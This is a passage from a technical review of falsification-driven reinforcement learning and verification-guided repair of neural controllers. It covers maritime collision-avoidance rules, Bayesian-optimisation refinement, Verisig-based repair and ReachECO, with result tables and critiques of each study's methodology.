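Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2026), in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, applied the loop to the international rules for avoiding collisions at sea, known as COLREGs. The controller steers a vessel that must give way to one other vessel when the two cross, meet head-on or overtake. With the study's settings, each rule has this form, with times in seconds:

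$$G_{[0,1200]}\big(\text{encounter} \rightarrow F_{[60,135]}(\text{turned by } 20^\circ) \wedge F_{[60,210]}(\text{off the collision course})\big)$$

An encounter counts once it has lasted a minute. The vessel then has 75 seconds to turn by at least 20 degrees and 150 seconds to get off the collision course.

A vessel that never meets another one satisfies this formula automatically, so the falsifier works in two stages. If a run contains no encounter, the falsifier searches for inputs that bring the run closer to one. Once there is an encounter, it minimises the margin of the give-way manoeuvre. To reduce masking, Müller and colleagues also convert every margin into a time, for example by dividing distances by the top speed.

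In each training iteration, the falsifier takes 16 random starting situations and varies the other vessel's acceleration and turning, with up to 320 simulations for each situation. The resulting scenarios enter a pool of 1,024, from which training draws at random. The oldest scenarios leave the pool first, so each is gone after 64 iterations. After that, nothing prevents the controller from failing in the same way again. The other vessel must obey its own rules, so the falsifier doesn't count that vessel's violations as failures of the controller.

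Müller and colleagues trained ten controllers with each of three search methods: CMA-ES, simulated annealing and particle swarm optimisation, which moves a group of candidate inputs towards the best ones found so far. They trained another ten on random scenarios as a baseline. They tuned the training settings for the baseline and reused them for the rest, which should favour the baseline. However, the falsifiers ran up to 5,120 extra simulations per iteration, which are not included in the count of training steps.

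They tested all the controllers on 10,000 random scenarios and on 10,000 scenarios from the falsifiers' training pools. The ranges below cover the three search methods.

| | Random scenarios: baseline | Random scenarios: with falsifier | Falsified scenarios: baseline | Falsified scenarios: with falsifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an encounter | 21.0% | 33.1–37.6% | 66.1% | 47.1–49.8% |
| Rule obeyed in those runs | 78.3% | 89.2–90.0% | 35.9% | 71.7–73.3% |
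| Violations among all runs | 4.3% | 3.4–3.7% | 42.4% | 13.2–13.3% |

Training on the failures cut violations by more than two thirds on falsified scenarios. The results on random scenarios are less clear. The new controllers obeyed the rule more often when it applied, but they also got into more encounters, so the share of all runs with a violation barely fell. That drop is smaller than the variation between training runs.

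Müller and colleagues have good reason to focus on the runs with an encounter. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) points out that a controller can satisfy its specification without ever meeting the situation that the specification addresses. However, each controller's steering partly determines which runs contain an encounter, so the second row of the table compares the controllers on different sets of situations.

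The loss in performance is large. On random scenarios, the baseline vessel reached its destination in 75.1% of runs and the others in only 44.3% to 46.7%. In the crossing and overtaking examples that Müller and colleagues plot, the controller trained with a falsifier makes wider evasive turns. A baseline with a heavier penalty for breaking the rules might also have followed them more often and reached its destination less often. The study did not include one, so its results do not separate the effect of the counterexamples from that of general caution.

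### Fixing one failure can cause another

Training on failures alone can make a controller worse. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta compared four ways of training PPO controllers in *Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization*. The table shows how many failures they reported for each. Their searches used up to 200 simulations per round.

| Task | Penalty for violations | Counterexamples only | Ordinary runs and counterexamples | Local correction |
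|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 179 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Pendulum | 89 | 102 | 0 | 89 |
| Two-legged robot | 45 | 145 | 41 | 0 |
| Lunar lander | 42 | 18 | 5 | 0 |

The controllers trained only on counterexamples failed in new ways because they had not kept the skills of the original. Mixing in ordinary runs removed every failure on the cart-pole and the pendulum. It cut the robot's failures from 145 to 41, only slightly fewer than the 45 with a penalty alone. The last column shows the pair's own method, which trains a small separate controller from the states just before each violation, then nudges the original network towards that controller's actions. The pair write that the corrected controllers had no counterexamples, but their table lists 89 for the pendulum.

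Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, make preservation a formal requirement. Their algorithm divides the starting states into small regions and uses a verifier, Verisig, to prove as many of them safe as it can. It also simulates 100 starting states from each region to find the ones that fail. It then repairs the failing regions one at a time by adding random noise to the network's weights and using simulated annealing to maximise

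$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{s \,\in\, \text{failing}} \rho(s) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{LK}\sum_{s \,\in\, \text{protected}} \log \rho(s)$$

K is the number of sampled states per region, L is the number of protected regions and λ sets the weight given to protection. The logarithm falls sharply as a protected state's robustness nears zero. The algorithm also rejects any change that makes a protected state fail. At the end, Verisig checks every region again.

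Lu and colleagues tested this on two small networks. One steers an underwater vehicle that must stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipe for 30 seconds, and the other drives the mountain car up its hill within 110 seconds.

| | Underwater vehicle | Mountain car |
|---|---|---|
| Failing regions before repair | 896 of 2,000 | 523 of 900 |
| Repaired with protection | 730 | 123 |
| Repaired without protection | 730 | 189 |
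| Verified regions that lost their proof, with protection | 0 of 141 | 0 of 366 |
| Verified regions that lost their proof, without protection | 9 of 141 | 29 of 366 |

Protection prevented no repairs on the first task, but it prevented about a third of the repairs on the second. A version that used gradients instead of random changes repaired no regions on either task, because every step it tried broke a protected state.

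The guarantee covers only regions that pass the final verification. For the underwater vehicle, the number of such regions rose from 141 to 173, so at least 698 of the 730 repaired regions have no proof. The algorithm counts them as repaired because none of their 100 sampled states fails any more, but it uses those same states during the repair. New samples from the same regions would be a fairer test.

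The repair does not protect regions with neither a proof nor a known failure, and the mountain car had 11 of these. Fixing 123 of the 523 failing regions should have left 400, but 410 failed after the repair. Unless one of these figures is wrong, 10 of the 11 unprotected regions must have started to fail.

Verification is also slow. Verifying one region of the mountain car took about 33 minutes on average, so a single pass over all 900 regions takes about 490 hours of processor time, and the method needs two passes.

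*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method, ReachECO, that avoids global changes to the network. It applies to controllers that divide the state space into cells and output one fixed action in each. When verification fails, ReachECO works backwards in time to find a cell where a different action would still prevent the violation. Changing only the last action may be too late, since a car, for example, may have to brake many steps before a collision. ReachECO patches the chosen cells, leaves all others unchanged and repeats the verification from the first step that the patch affects.

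If this succeeds, the proof covers every allowed starting state up to the chosen time limit. The algorithm always ends, but it may not find a repair. Kresse and colleagues repaired controllers for cruise control and two other tasks. The exact patches depend on the cell structure, so they don't carry over to an ordinary neural network.

### Testing with the tool used for training

Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta report no remaining counterexamples, based on the same kind of Bayesian search that supplied the training failures. This confirms that the training removed the failures the search could find, but it provides little evidence about any others.

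*DreamTest* (2026), a study of search-based testing for DRL agents, warns that a failure recorded during training may no longer occur with the final agent, and that a search that starts from known failures may just replay them. Its remedy is to rerun every scenario with the final agent and count only new failures.

The maritime study falls between these cases. Müller and colleagues ran the final controllers on every test scenario rather than relying on old results. The falsified scenarios came in roughly equal shares from 30 training runs. For any one controller, only about 3% came from its own training, and about two thirds came from a different search method. But all of them targeted earlier versions of the controllers, and Müller and colleagues did not report a new search for remaining weaknesses in the finished ones.

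### Failures that never enter the loop

A falsifier that stalls in a local optimum finds no counterexamples in the regions it never reaches, so the controller gets no training there. Suppose a cruise controller has two faults, each causing failure on a different 0.1% of inputs, and the falsifier always finds the first but stalls before reaching the second. After training removes the first fault, the falsification rate drops from 100% to zero, but the share of failing inputs only halves. A check with 300 random simulations would miss the second fault 74% of the time. Retraining changes the whole network, so it could also make the second fault more common.

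The loop may sometimes correct this by itself. If training makes the easiest limit hard to break, another margin may become the smallest and lead the next search towards a different fault. This doesn't help if the search cannot reach the second fault.

Using several optimisers during training, such as the three from the maritime study, offers only partial protection. All three minimise the same robustness score over the same kind of input signal, so a flat region or a badly scaled margin can mislead them all. A developer can learn more from a final test with a quite different method that was not used in training, such as a search that explores the plant's outputs without using robustness.
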